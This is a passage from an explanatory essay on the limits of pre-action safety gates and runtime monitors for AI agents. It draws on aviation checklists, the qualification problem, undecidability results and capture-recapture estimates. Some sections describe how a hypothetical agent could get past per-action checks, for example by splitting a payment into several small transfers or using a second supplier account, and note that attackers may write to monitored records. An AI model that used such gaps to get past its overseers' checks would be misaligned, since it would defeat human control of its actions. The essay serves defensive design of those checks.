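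These scores are a rough measure, because a principle counted as covered if certain keywords appeared in the text, and the instructions to the models already contained the principles. The second problem is limited, since the same instructions produced almost no matches for the 8 governance principles when the models analysed car brakes. The amount of text also mattered. Expanding the tool's description from 227 words to 490, without adding any components, raised the weaker pair's coverage from 3 of the 8 principles to all 8. The pair covered 4 with a description of only 66 words, so coverage doesn't simply rise with length, but a more detailed description clearly helps a model find more.

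*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) uses STPA to test whether language models can give complete answers, on the grounds that STPA is a "closed-world" task. That description is fair once the document is fixed, because a model can then find every unsafe control action that follows from it, and a missing one is a definite error. But for a real system, someone has to write the document first.

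No safety engineers have independently scored the analyses in Tetteh and colleagues' study, so nobody knows how many hazards an expert would have added. The researchers describe the tool as an aid to expert review, and one of its automatic checks rejects any analysis whose text describes it as "complete".

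## How do aviation checklists handle situations nobody listed?

Airline pilots work from finite checklists on every flight, and the people who write them don't claim they cover everything. When no checklist fits, the captain decides what to do and may depart from procedure in an emergency. Reports from crews and accident investigators then lead to new or better checklists. A company can easily give its agent's gate a list, but aviation relies on the captain and these reports to deal with most of what its lists leave out.

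### Normal and non-normal checklists

Crews use normal checklists to confirm that an aircraft is ready for the next stage of an ordinary flight. Before takeoff, for example, they check the position of the flaps, the movable parts of the wing that add lift at low speed. They use non-normal checklists, which consist mostly of actions to take, to respond to faults such as an engine fire or a loss of hydraulic pressure. Crews run normal checklists several times a day but rarely need non-normal ones.

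*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a study for NASA, describes two ways to run a normal checklist. With a do-list, the pilots set each control as they read the item. With challenge and response, they first set up the aircraft from memory, and then one pilot reads out each item while the other checks it and replies. Most airlines prefer challenge and response because the checklist catches mistakes in the set-up, whereas a do-list has no later check to catch a skipped item.

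The five questions about `orders-test` resemble a normal checklist. They are the same every time, each has a known good answer, and they come after the agent has decided what to do. But they provide a second look only if the answers come from a source other than the agent. If the agent reports the age of the backup, the gate loses the advantage of challenge and response. The gate also has no non-normal checklist. When an answer is "no", it can deny or escalate, but it has no instructions for dealing with the problem.

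### Which items belong on the list

US regulations require an airline's approved checklist to include "each item necessary" for the crew to check for safety before starting the engines, taking off or landing, and in engine and system emergencies. Read literally, this requires the checklist to be complete. But the regulation gives no test for whether an item is necessary, and Degani and Wiener found that the government inspector assigned to each airline had almost total authority to decide.

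Designers disagree even about simple items, such as whether to list the pilots' shoulder harnesses. Some would leave them out because pilots fasten them by habit and forgetting one is very unlikely to cause an accident. Boeing's policy for the 757 was to include only steps whose omission would directly affect normal operation, and to leave out anything the aircraft's computers already monitored. Not every airline agreed, and for the period from engine start to takeoff, one airline's 757 checklist had 50 items while another's had 13. The same regulation applied to both, so its phrase "each item necessary" can't have had a very definite meaning.

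Adding a checklist item is easier than removing one. One airline's 757s twice landed while flight attendants were still standing in the aisle. The airline relied on the "no smoking" sign, which came on automatically with the landing gear, to tell them to prepare the cabin. In response, an inspector had the pilots operate the sign by hand and added this step to the checklist, which gave them another task during a busy part of the flight. Degani and Wiener warn that a checklist can become a "dumping site" for items included mainly to show managers and regulators that somebody has dealt with a problem. They also note that an airline's lawyers will always want to include a doubtful item.

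### How long lists go wrong

One airline's checklists for engine start, taxi and takeoff had 81 items on a short-haul aircraft that might make ten flights a day. Some aircraft had 76 items on the checklist used before the day's first engine start. Pilots complained that they accidentally skipped items on lists like these.

Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights without telling them what the study was about. Some pilots recited the list from memory at night, with the card in hand and the light off. Others read out several items at once and got the answers back the same way. The pilot who was flying often gave the correct reply immediately, without looking at the control.

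In 1988, the crew of Delta Flight 1141 took off from Dallas-Fort Worth without extending the flaps, and the aircraft crashed shortly afterwards. The cockpit recording includes the checklist challenge "flaps" and, less than a second later, a pilot's reply, "fifteen, fifteen, green light". This was the reply the checklist called for, but it was false because the flaps were not extended.

A study of nuclear power plants, cited by Degani and Wiener, estimated that operators miss roughly one checklist item in a hundred when the list has no way to tick items off, and three in a thousand when it does. If omissions are independent and each item has probability p of being missed, the chance of missing at least one of n items is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01, this gives 12% for a list of 13 items and 53% for a list of 76. The study also found that p may increase as the list grows, in which case adding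 an item makes operators more likely to miss the existing ones.

Suppose that 13 items each guard against a fault that is present on one flight in a thousand, and that crews catch 99% of these faults. A designer adds an item for a fault that occurs once in 100,000 flights. The longer list makes crews slightly more careless, so that they now catch 98.9%. In a million flights, the new item catches about 10 faults, but crews miss 13 more of the old ones. The longer list covers more kinds of fault and lets more faults through. (These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the effect of a single extra item.)

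Shortening the list does not fully solve the problem either. Two of the six 757 crews in the study skipped the checklists for most of a short flight, and Degani and Wiener suspect that the short list tempted them to rely on memory. *Cockpit Checklists* (1993), a later version of the study, recommends repeating a few critical items, such as the flap setting, because a late runway change may require a new setting. It acknowledges that this conflicts with its advice to keep checklists brief.

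### When no checklist fits

*The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) calls it "of course, impossible" to develop a checklist for every possible situation. Even if it were possible, pilots would struggle to find the right page in so large a handbook, or to remember under stress that the page existed. Unrelated faults can also occur together, and a hundred faults can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, too many to write a procedure for each. The paper concludes that checklists should cover situations that are common or reasonably predictable.

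A checklist can cover a fault but miss the context in which it occurs. One crew used the checklist for smoke in the cabin while their aircraft was on the ground. They followed its step to turn off two fans, which is appropriate in flight, but on the ground one of those fans provides the main cooling for the electronics, which then overheated. STPA's context tables are meant to reveal this kind of unsafe control action, and a table with a column for "in flight or on the ground" would have had a row for it.

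In *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, Burian and Barshi (2003) studied how crews manage emergencies by reviewing incident reports that pilots and others had voluntarily submitted to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. They called an emergency "textbook" if it generally involved a single fault, crews often practised it in simulators, and a good checklist existed for it.

| | Handled well | Not handled well |
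|---|---|---|
| Textbook emergency | 19 | 3 |
| Other emergency | 6 | 79 |

Crews handled 86% of the textbook emergencies well, but only 7% of the others. These figures come from reports, which people mostly file when something has gone wrong, so they aren't rates for aviation as a whole. We also can't tell from the table how much of the difference is due to the checklists, since textbook emergencies are simpler and crews have more practice with them. "Not handled well" includes problems with the materials crews had to use as well as the crews' own mistakes. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that leaving unlisted cases to skilled people doesn't guarantee they will go well.

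Training offers limited help. Burian and colleagues say that crews in the simulator rarely, if ever, face a situation that has no procedure, or one whose procedure doesn't work as expected. Under stress, people also focus on fewer things and hold less in memory. In 1996, a blocked sensor gave the captain of a Boeing 757 false airspeed readings. The crew agreed that the backup instrument was correct but never used it to fly the aircraft, which crashed.

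### The captain's authority

The regulation that requires airlines to have approved checklists also requires crews to follow them. A separate US rule allows the captain to deviate from prescribed procedures, as far as safety requires, in an emergency that calls for immediate decision and action. The captain must report the deviation in writing afterwards.

Airlines differ in how much they want captains to use this freedom. According to Burian and colleagues, some managers may expect a crew to complete every relevant checklist, while others let the crew decide which ones to complete, and airlines typically don't write these expectations down. The freedom also carries a risk. Degani and Wiener cite an analysis of 93 major accidents, which found that departing from basic procedures was the main factor in the accidents crews caused. Most of these departures were presumably not responses to a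 situation outside the list, but a pilot who is used to skipping items may not notice whether the list covers the situation.

### A checklist that assumed high altitude

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, flew into a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet, shortly after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later, the captain landed the aircraft on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

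The handbook had a checklist for the failure of both engines. Airbus had designed it for failures above 20,000 feet because its aircraft spend much more time at higher altitudes, and had not considered writing one for low altitude. The first part covered restarting the engines, and the crew never got to the later parts, which covered landing without power. One early step called for a speed of 300 knots so that airflow could turn the engines, but the aircraft reached at most 214 knots after hitting the birds. The first officer read out the step, said "we don't have that", and moved on.

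He then spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight the engines, according to the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents. The birds had damaged the engines too badly for this to work, but the crew had no way of knowing that. So the list failed because it assumed that the crew would have plenty of height and that the engines might restart.

The captain departed from the checklist in several ways. About ten seconds after the birds struck, he started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity. The checklist placed this step after two 30-second waits. According to the board's findings, in the FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025), the early start improved the outcome because it kept the electronic protection against stalling available. He also set the flaps to position 2 instead of 3, as the checklist required, to keep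 enough speed to level off above the water, and the board considered this reasonable.

The most important decision was where to land. The checklist item for it amounted to telling the crew to decide on a landing strategy. Like the question "Would this action cause harm?", that item covers every case but relies on the user to know the answer. The captain believed that returning to LaGuardia would be an "irrevocable choice", with no alternative if the aircraft fell short.

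In simulations after the accident, pilots who turned back immediately reached a runway in 8 of 15 usable attempts. Investigators also ran one attempt with a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and choosing a response, and it failed. The board found that ditching in the river had offered the best chance of survival.

Another omission came from an earlier improvement to the list. In 2005, Airbus had added the ditching steps to the engine-failure checklist because crews found it hard to switch between procedures. The combined checklist left out a step from the separate ditching checklist for silencing the ground-proximity alarm. During the last minute and a half, the crew therefore heard repeated terrain warnings about a descent they already knew about.

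After the accident, the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* recommended that manufacturers fill one gap by writing a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude. It also called for design guidelines that would give crews ways out of an unsuitable checklist, which should help with gaps that nobody has found yet.

### Many checklists at once

On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart as the aircraft climbed away from Singapore. Pieces of a turbine disc went through the wing, tore open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring. The aircraft's computers displayed one procedure after another, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through them before landing safely.

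The list failed here because it was designed for faults that come one at a time, or are few enough to treat separately. Each procedure dealt with one system, but the damage affected many, and a step that is right for one fault can be wrong when there is another. For example, the procedure on the computers was to move fuel between tanks to rebalance the aircraft, but the crew decided against it because they no longer trusted the damaged fuel system.

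The ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the official Australian report, credits the crew with completing the required actions for a "multitude of system failures". The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the report also commends them for working as a team and following standard procedures. So the checklists largely succeeded, and people decided how to apply them together. The crew also had unusual resources. The aircraft could still fly for a long time, and five pilots were in the cockpit because two were there for a routine check.

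A crew with less time can't work this way. In 1988, an 18-foot section of the fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. Burian and colleagues report that the crew landed 13 minutes later, having completed all or much of an estimated 17 checklists, largely from memory. One of the pilots recalled having time to consult the written lists only twice.

### No procedure at all

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart in flight. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, which moved the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had thought losing all three was so unlikely that crews did not need a procedure for it. Burian and colleagues cite the accident as an emergency for which crews had no checklist.

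The crew found that they could steer roughly by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. An instructor pilot who happened to be travelling as a passenger operated the throttles while the crew worked on other problems. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but the aircraft broke up on landing, and 112 of the 296 people on board died.

The three hydraulic systems were assumed to be independent backups for one another, but a single event could disable all of them. A database and its backup have the same weakness when they are on the same volume. A checklist can confirm that three hydraulic systems work, or that a backup exists, without revealing that one failure could disable all three systems or destroy both copies of the data.

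These three cases are famous partly because the crews did so well, so they probably make relying on the captain look better than it is. The incident reports and the 757 crash help correct that impression.

### What software changes

Several of the reasons for keeping an aviation checklist short don't apply to a gate. A program doesn't get tired, memorise the list, or answer an item without checking it, and it can find one page among ten thousand in a fraction of a second. In a 1982 simulator experiment that Degani and Wiener describe, pilots made significantly fewer errors with a computerised checklist that sensed the state of the aircraft than with a paper one, though they took longer. If a program can answer every question from reliable data, the gate can have hundreds of questions, and the risk of skipped items is no reason to leave one out.

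But software can fail in other ways. Delta Flight 1141 and a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed at Detroit in 1987 both had automatic warnings for an incorrect takeoff setting, but neither warning sounded when the crews began takeoff without extending the flaps.

A long list can also make a gate block too many harmless actions. If each of 76 questions has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless action, and these errors are independent, the gate will block 53% of harmless actions. The same arithmetic applies to a pilot who skips items. Somebody will then be tempted to loosen the gate's rules or approve exceptions without reading them. A person who answers one of the gate's questions also gets tired, as Anthropic's testers did over a session of permission prompts.

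### What a gate lacks

A captain has the authority to proceed when a checklist condition isn't met and to refuse a step the checklist calls for. On Flight 1549, the crew carried on although they couldn't meet the condition for 300 knots. On Qantas 32, they refused to move fuel although the procedure called for it. The equivalents for a gate would be allowing an action despite a "no" and refusing one despite five yeses.

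The second is the one that matters for `orders-test`. All five answers are yes, so fixed rules allow the deletion, and nobody looks for a reason to stop. Q5 brings in a person, but a person who sees only a short prompt has much less information than a captain with instruments, a view out of the window and a crew to consult. The captain also has a personal interest in the outcome. If the engineer who approves the deletion has never heard of the month-end report, the authority to refuse won't help.

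An agent usually has more time than a pilot, who can't put off landing if the engines fail. A gate can therefore respond to many unfamiliar situations by doing nothing until someone has looked into them. Doing nothing can also cause harm, as in the crash at Warsaw, but delaying a deletion by a day usually just means storing the data for another day.

### Revising the list

Aviation checklists improve because people report what went wrong. Degani and Wiener say the strength of NASA's reporting system is that pilots explain in their own words what happened and why, and sometimes suggest a remedy. One pilot wrote that no checklist covered landing gear that wouldn't retract, and that having one might have made the problem easy to fix. Many reports describe incidents in which nobody was hurt, so checklists can improve without an accident.

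The checklist for one newly acquired commuter aircraft was revised seven times between January and May 1987, and investigators thought the revisions might have confused the crews. In *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, Burian found that many of the developers' expectations about how crews will use their checklists don't match what happens in real emergencies.

A company can change a gate overnight without retraining anybody. Comparing the old and new versions with a solver could catch an omission like the lost step for silencing the alarm. The company can also test a proposed question on the log of past actions to see which actions it would have stopped.

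Getting the reports is harder. A pilot who nearly lands without the flaps down knows something went wrong. But the gate's log for `orders-test` contains five yeses and an approval, just as it would for a harmless deletion. When the month-end accounts fail to close, the finance team will complain about a broken report. Unless someone connects that complaint with a deletion two weeks earlier, nobody will know the checklist needs another question.

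## Are there theoretical limits on a complete list?

Even if the company learned of every bad deletion and added a question each time, it might never finish the list. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, argued in the 1970s that nobody can write down all the conditions an ordinary action depends on. Computer scientists have also proved that no program can answer certain questions correctly in every case, and several recent papers apply these proofs to AI agents. The proofs rely on assumptions that don't hold for a gate with a short list of factual questions, so McCarthy's problem is more serious for a checklist.

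### The potato in the tailpipe

In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1977) discusses a puzzle about crossing a river by boat. A program needs a rule to solve it, such as "if people get into a boat and it moves to the other bank, they end up on the other bank." This rule is false for a rowboat with a leak or no oars. One can add those exceptions, but a critic can always demand another, such as a diesel boat that fails because a passing hawk drops a cow turd onto its exhaust stack. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

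The better-known example, which *Reasoning About Action II* (Ginsberg and Smith, 1988) credits to McCarthy, is about starting a car. Turning the key starts the engine only if there is fuel in the tank, the battery is connected, the wiring is intact and there is no potato in the tailpipe. Drivers don't normally check for a potato. *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 1996) points out that checking wouldn't guarantee a clear tailpipe anyway, because somebody could put a potato in while the driver walks round to the door.

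These conditions concern whether an action works, whereas a gate is meant to prevent harm. The difference disappears if the intention includes doing no damage. For example, "Delete `orders-test` without destroying anything that someone needs" fails if a finance report reads from it, and anyone can keep listing other ways it might fail.

Ginsberg and Smith distinguish three difficulties: a program may lack the vocabulary to express a condition, there may be too many conditions to write down, and there may be too many to check every time. They address only the last two, but the first also matters for a gate. A gate whose data covers only labels, backups and approvals cannot represent a court order.

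Their remedy is to predict an action's result and check whether it would violate a general constraint. For example, the constraint that an engine can't run with a blocked exhaust applies whether the blockage is a potato, snow or a tennis ball. Similarly, the company could require that every scheduled job still have its data after a deletion, instead of adding a separate question for each job.

This shortens the list, but somebody still has to think of the constraints and specify which actions each one can block. A potato in a car's tailpipe might stop the car from starting, or the engine might blow the potato out. Ginsberg and Smith observe that a potato in an exhaust nozzle surely wouldn't stop the space shuttle.

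### Assuming that nothing else is wrong

People manage to use cars because they assume that nothing is wrong unless they have a reason to think otherwise. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) turns this habit into a formal rule for concluding that the only things with some property are those that can be shown to have it. If all we know about blocks is that A, B and C are blocks, the rule lets us conclude that there are no others.

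Let A(P) be everything we know about a property P. For any other property Φ, circumscription allows this step:

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

In words, if a property Φ fits everything we know about P, and everything with Φ also has P, then only things with Φ have P. In the example, P is "is a block" and Φ is "is A, B or C".

McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, uses a single predicate, *ab* for "abnormal", to stand for whatever might go wrong. The company could write:

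- Deleting x is harmless unless x is abnormal.
- If a court order covers x, then x is abnormal.
- If a scheduled job still needs x, then x is abnormal.

Circumscription keeps the set of abnormal things as small as these statements permit. It therefore adds the unwritten conclusion that x is abnormal *only* if a court order covers it or a scheduled job needs it. If the known facts don't imply either for `orders-test`, the program concludes that the deletion is harmless.

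The added conclusion serves the same purpose as D4, the statement in the runway example that there was no fourth reason for the wheels not to turn. An engineer had to assert D4, but circumscription adds such a statement to any list, however bad. If the list had no exceptions, circumscription would imply that nothing can go wrong. The method lets a program act on an incomplete list, but its conclusion is not evidence that the list is complete.

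Unlike ordinary logic, circumscription allows a new premise to invalidate an old conclusion, and it needs to. If the company adds that the month-end report reads from `orders-test`, and that a database which a report reads is abnormal, the program no longer concludes that the deletion is harmless. The company can add these facts without changing its earlier statements. McCarthy considered this an advantage over probabilities, which normally require defining the space of all possibilities first.

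McCarthy also distinguishes between using circumscription in a puzzle and using it in life. He imagines someone who solves the river puzzle by walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. Told that there is no bridge, they propose a helicopter, and then object that a sea monster might swallow the boat. These replies break the convention that nothing relevant exists beyond what the puzzle mentions or common sense implies. That convention doesn't apply to a real river, which may well have a bridge nearby. In life, McCarthy writes, circumscription is "a rule of conjecture", and its conclusion is correct only if we have taken all the relevant facts into account. The Open Agent Passport's rules depend on the same conjecture when they allow a call that matches no reason for denial.

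Thielscher found a further problem when one action affects the next. Suppose somebody tries to put a potato in a car's tailpipe and then tries to start the car. We expect the potato to go in and the engine to fail, which counts as one abnormality. But if the potato won't go in, for no apparent reason, and the engine starts, that also counts as one abnormality, so minimizing abnormalities doesn't favor the outcome we expect. Thielscher solves this by assuming that nothing is abnormal at the outset, but letting each action change that. An agent's gate needs something similar, because the agent's own earlier actions can make the next one dangerous.

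### What Rice's theorem rules out

Circumscription is a way to reason when facts are missing, whereas the theory of computation also covers questions that a program may be unable to answer even with all the facts.

Rice's theorem (1953) is the result that papers on agent safety cite most often. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) gives two conditions for applying it. First, the programs must be written in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any computation, as Python can. Second, the property being checked must be semantic, meaning it depends on what a program does rather than how its text is written, and non-trivial, meaning some programs have it and others don't. Under these conditions, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

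Pérez-Acle (2026) illustrates the limit with an example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. Suppose an agent submits a script that performs some calculation and then, if the calculation ever finishes, deletes the production database. The script is harmless exactly when the calculation never finishes. A gate that judged all such scripts correctly could therefore determine whether each calculation will finish, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do that for all calculations.

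One of these scripts could search the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and delete the database if it finds one. The script is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not proved or disproved.

Pérez-Acle shows that running a script in isolation for long enough will reveal any forbidden action it is going to take, but that no set of rules backed by checkable evidence can clear every safe script. If the requirement is that every customer eventually gets an answer, such rules can't confirm every violation either. Adding rules never solves the problem, because any rulebook n bits long that clears only safe scripts will fail to clear some safe script of about n bits.

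These results assume arbitrary programs with unlimited time and memory. If scripts must stop after a fixed number of steps, a gate can decide every case by running them in isolation, though any checker that is always right will need nearly the whole allowance for some of them. The results also describe the worst case. From simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle concludes that the trouble comes from programs built to cause it, and that typical programs rarely do. (This is less comforting if an attacker can influence what the agent writes.)

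A gate can also refuse some safe scripts. For example, it could accept only scripts that have no loops and call only functions from a short approved list. Rice's theorem implies that a gate which never approves a harmful script must refuse some harmless ones. Many companies would accept that loss of usefulness.

The proposal to delete `orders-test` is a function name with a few parameters, not an arbitrary program, and the gate's decision depends on five yes-or-no answers. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from checking all 32 combinations. It becomes relevant if the company gives the agent a tool that runs any Python script and requires the gate to evaluate each script from its text.

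Some recent papers blur the distinction between predicting what a program will do and checking each action before it happens. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), for example, lists "This agent stays within its refund limit" among the properties that Rice's theorem makes undecidable. That is correct if the task is to predict from an arbitrary program's code every refund it will ever make. But a gate can enforce the limit without any prediction, by keeping a running total and refusing any refund that would exceed the limit.

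*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail can block exactly the programs in a non-trivial dangerous set. This result again concerns arbitrary programs. The paper also proves that no finite blacklist can block all the dangerous programs, because there are infinitely many of them. A finite list of questions doesn't have this weakness, because a single question, such as whether a script contains a loop, can exclude infinitely many programs.

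*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) recommends writing undecidable policies on the assumption that whatever enforces them will make errors.

### Whether a right can leak

Q2 is whether the agent is permitted to delete. The answer is less reassuring if agents can pass permissions to one another. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied whether a computer can work out where a permission might end up.

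"Protection in Operating Systems" represents a system as a table. Each user or running program has a row, each file or other object has a column, and each cell contains the rights the user or program has over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. A command checks that certain rights are present, then performs simple operations such as adding a right or creating an object. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give another user the right to read it. The question is whether any sequence of commands can put a particular right into a cell that didn't have it.

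Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every access-control system, whether some sequence of commands could add a given right to a table cell that lacked it. The commands contain no loops, but a sequence of them can imitate any computer. Rights in the table act as symbols in the computer's memory, and commands that create new rows add memory as needed. One can arrange the commands so that a certain right appears exactly when the imitated computer reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always determine whether the right will appear could therefore determine whether any program will halt, which Turing proved impossible.

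The proof relies on an unlimited supply of new rows. If no command can create anything, the table has a fixed size and only finitely many possible contents. With three agents, four databases and two rights, there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 places where a right is either present or absent. That gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible tables, which an ordinary laptop can search. But each additional place doubles the number of tables, and Harrison and colleagues show that even this restricted problem is among the hardest that can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory.

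Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm that decides whether a right can leak in systems where each command performs only one operation. A command in such a system can either create an object or hand out a right, so creating many objects doesn't help a right to spread. This limits the length of the shortest sequence of commands that causes a leak, and a program can try every sequence up to that length. They considered such systems too simple to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected an error in the proof of how hard this case is, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

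The general result still allows for proofs that particular systems are safe, and the paper says it "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems. Safety is easy to check when a company's agents can't grant rights or create accounts, because an agent's rights never spread.

More generally, a program can check a finite set of rules exhaustively if each variable has finitely many values. This is sometimes possible even when a variable has infinitely many values. For example, a backup could be any number of minutes old, but Q4 only compares its age with 24 hours, so two cases cover every possible age.

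### Small transfers that exceed a limit

Checking every action individually can still miss harm that builds up over several actions. Suppose a company wants to pay no supplier more than $1,000 a day, and its pre-action check rejects any single transfer above $500. An agent proposes four $400 transfers to the same supplier on the same day. Each one passes, and the supplier receives $1,600.

The third transfer breaks the limit because it takes the total from $800 to $1,200. But it has the same amount, recipient and purpose as the first. No question about the transfer itself can distinguish the two, so adding more such questions wouldn't help. The gate needs a record of earlier transfers.

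Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes a gate that keeps a counter for each recipient and day. If *spent* is the total so far, *v* is the proposed amount and *c* is the cap, it allows the transfer only when

*spent* + *v* ≤ *c*

With a cap of $1,000, the gate refuses the third transfer. The date comes from a trusted clock, so the agent can't choose when a new day starts.

Adding memory can bring undecidability back. Ray shows that if a policy can use two counters that go down as well as up, no algorithm can decide in general even whether the policy is non-trivial. An algorithm does exist for a restricted class of policies whose counters only go up, which covers spending caps. One reason is that a counter's exact value no longer matters once it reaches the cap.

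The counter also has to track the right unit. If caps apply to each supplier account and one person controls two accounts, the agent can pay $1,000 to each without exceeding either cap. A cap per person would prevent this, provided the company knows who owns the accounts.

Storing everything an agent has done would be unwieldy. *ActGov* (2026) reduces the history to a finite set of records, such as pending obligations, and applies its rules to those. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that policies of this kind may depend on parts of the record that an attacker can write to. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), monitors that check an agent while it runs offer the best combination of practicality and proven benefit, but their guarantees cover only one step or a short horizon.

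### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains in general terms what memory adds. It considers monitors that watch a program run and stop it just before it would break a policy, such as a ban on sending messages after reading a file.

Schneider's monitor exactly enforces a ban on sending messages after a file has been read, using a single bit of memory to distinguish two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first state, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and allows messages only in the first. A monitor without memory would have to forbid all messages or allow messages after a file has been read.

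Schneider proves that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every run that violates it does so within a finite number of steps, after which nothing can undo the violation. The cap on payments is a safety property because once the supplier has received $1,200, no later step can undo the violation.

A guarantee that every customer who pays eventually receives the service isn't a safety property. However long a customer has waited, the service might still come, so the monitor can never detect a violation. It can block the seller's other actions until the seller provides the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

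A deadline solves only part of this. "No customer waits more than an hour" is a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

Secrecy is difficult for a different reason. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor can observe only the actual run. Designers can avoid this problem with a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after the program reads a secret file. That protects the secret but also blocks harmless messages.

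Ray's analysis adds a limit for gates in front of irreversible actions. Suppose a policy requires a confirmation to eventually follow every payment. A monitor that can hold payments could wait for the confirmation and then release both. A gate that decides on each action as it comes must allow or refuse the payment before any confirmation exists. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it may block a payment that would have been confirmed.

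Ray's results on exact enforcement also assume that the gate receives correct answers. Schneider similarly notes that the policy on messages works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending one. Some ways may be obvious and others "buried deep within the bowels" of the system, and somebody has to find them all. The two-state monitor is correct, but whether it prevents leaks depends on facts that the theory assumes.

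### More computing power would not reveal the month-end report

If the gate had a computer that could instantly solve any mathematical problem, including those Turing showed no real computer can solve, it could judge the Goldbach script and determine whether a right could ever leak. It would still approve the deletion of `orders-test`, because the five answers are the same whether or not finance depends on the database.

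Pérez-Acle's theorem assumes that the gate knows the policy and can read the whole program, so the remaining obstacle is "computational, not informational." The company's obstacle is informational.

The company can avoid the limits of computation by restricting the agent. It can replace a tool that runs any script with a few fixed functions, set a time limit, or stop agents from creating accounts. Each restriction takes away something useful but makes questions about the agent's behaviour answerable.

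Restrictions can also help with missing facts, though they don't remove the need for those facts. The company could move its test databases to a network that only the test suite can reach. The engineers would then have made it true that "only the test suite reads from test databases", and the finance team's report would stop working on the day of the move, while the data still existed. But the engineers would need to know that the network had no other way in, and a court order would cover the records wherever the company kept them.

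## How can missing questions be estimated?

The company can't prove that its list covers everything that might go wrong with a deletion, but it can try to estimate how much is missing. Ecologists have a similar problem when they search part of a forest and want to know how many species live in all of it. Software testers have borrowed their methods, and doctors have a simple rule for complications that haven't happened yet. All these methods infer the unseen from what has been seen, so they can go badly wrong when the missing questions are of a different kind from the known ones.

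### Two teams and their overlap

Capture-recapture began as a way to count animals. Suppose a biologist catches 20 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A second catch of 18 fish includes 12 of the 20 marked fish, or 60%. If the second catch also contains 60% of all the fish in the lake, the lake has 30.

The same arithmetic works for questions. Two teams write checklists for the same gate without talking to each other. One lists n₁ = 20 questions, the other lists n₂ = 18, and m = 12 questions are on both lists. The estimated total is

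N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 18 / 12 = 30

Between them the teams have 20 + 18 − 12 = 26 different questions, so about 4 are missing.

This estimate assumes that the full set of questions stays the same while the teams work, and that somebody can tell when two differently worded questions are the same. It also assumes that a question on the first team's list is no more likely than any other to be on the second team's list. The last assumption is rarely true, because some questions are obvious to everybody.

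Suppose there are 40 questions. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 20 obvious ones, and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 obscure ones. On average, a team lists 16 obvious questions and 2 obscure ones, and the two lists share 13. The estimated total is then 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. The teams have found 23 questions between them, so they conclude that about 2 are missing when the true number is 17. The estimate is too low because both teams found mostly the same obvious questions, which makes their lists look more complete than they are.

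A blind spot that both teams share has no effect on the estimate. If nobody on either team knows about the month-end report, neither team will ask about it. Even if there were ten more such questions, the teams would still list 20 and 18 questions, with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 30.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on backups and the other on permissions, their lists will overlap very little, even if together they have found nearly everything.

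### The same clinic, analysed twice

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two analyses of a London service in which pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five people, matched by profession, listed what could go wrong. One group spent two hours on SWIFT, a form of brainstorming with "what if" questions. The other spent six hours, including lunch, on HFMEA, a healthcare version of failure modes and effects analysis.

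| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

The match counts differ because one risk on either list sometimes corresponds to two on the other. The HFMEA group gave the highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and 7 had no match at all.

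The groups differed in their members, method and time, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the disagreement. Potts and colleagues also cite a study by Shebl and colleagues in which two groups used the same method on the same process. Those groups drew similar maps of the process but identified only a few of the same risks.

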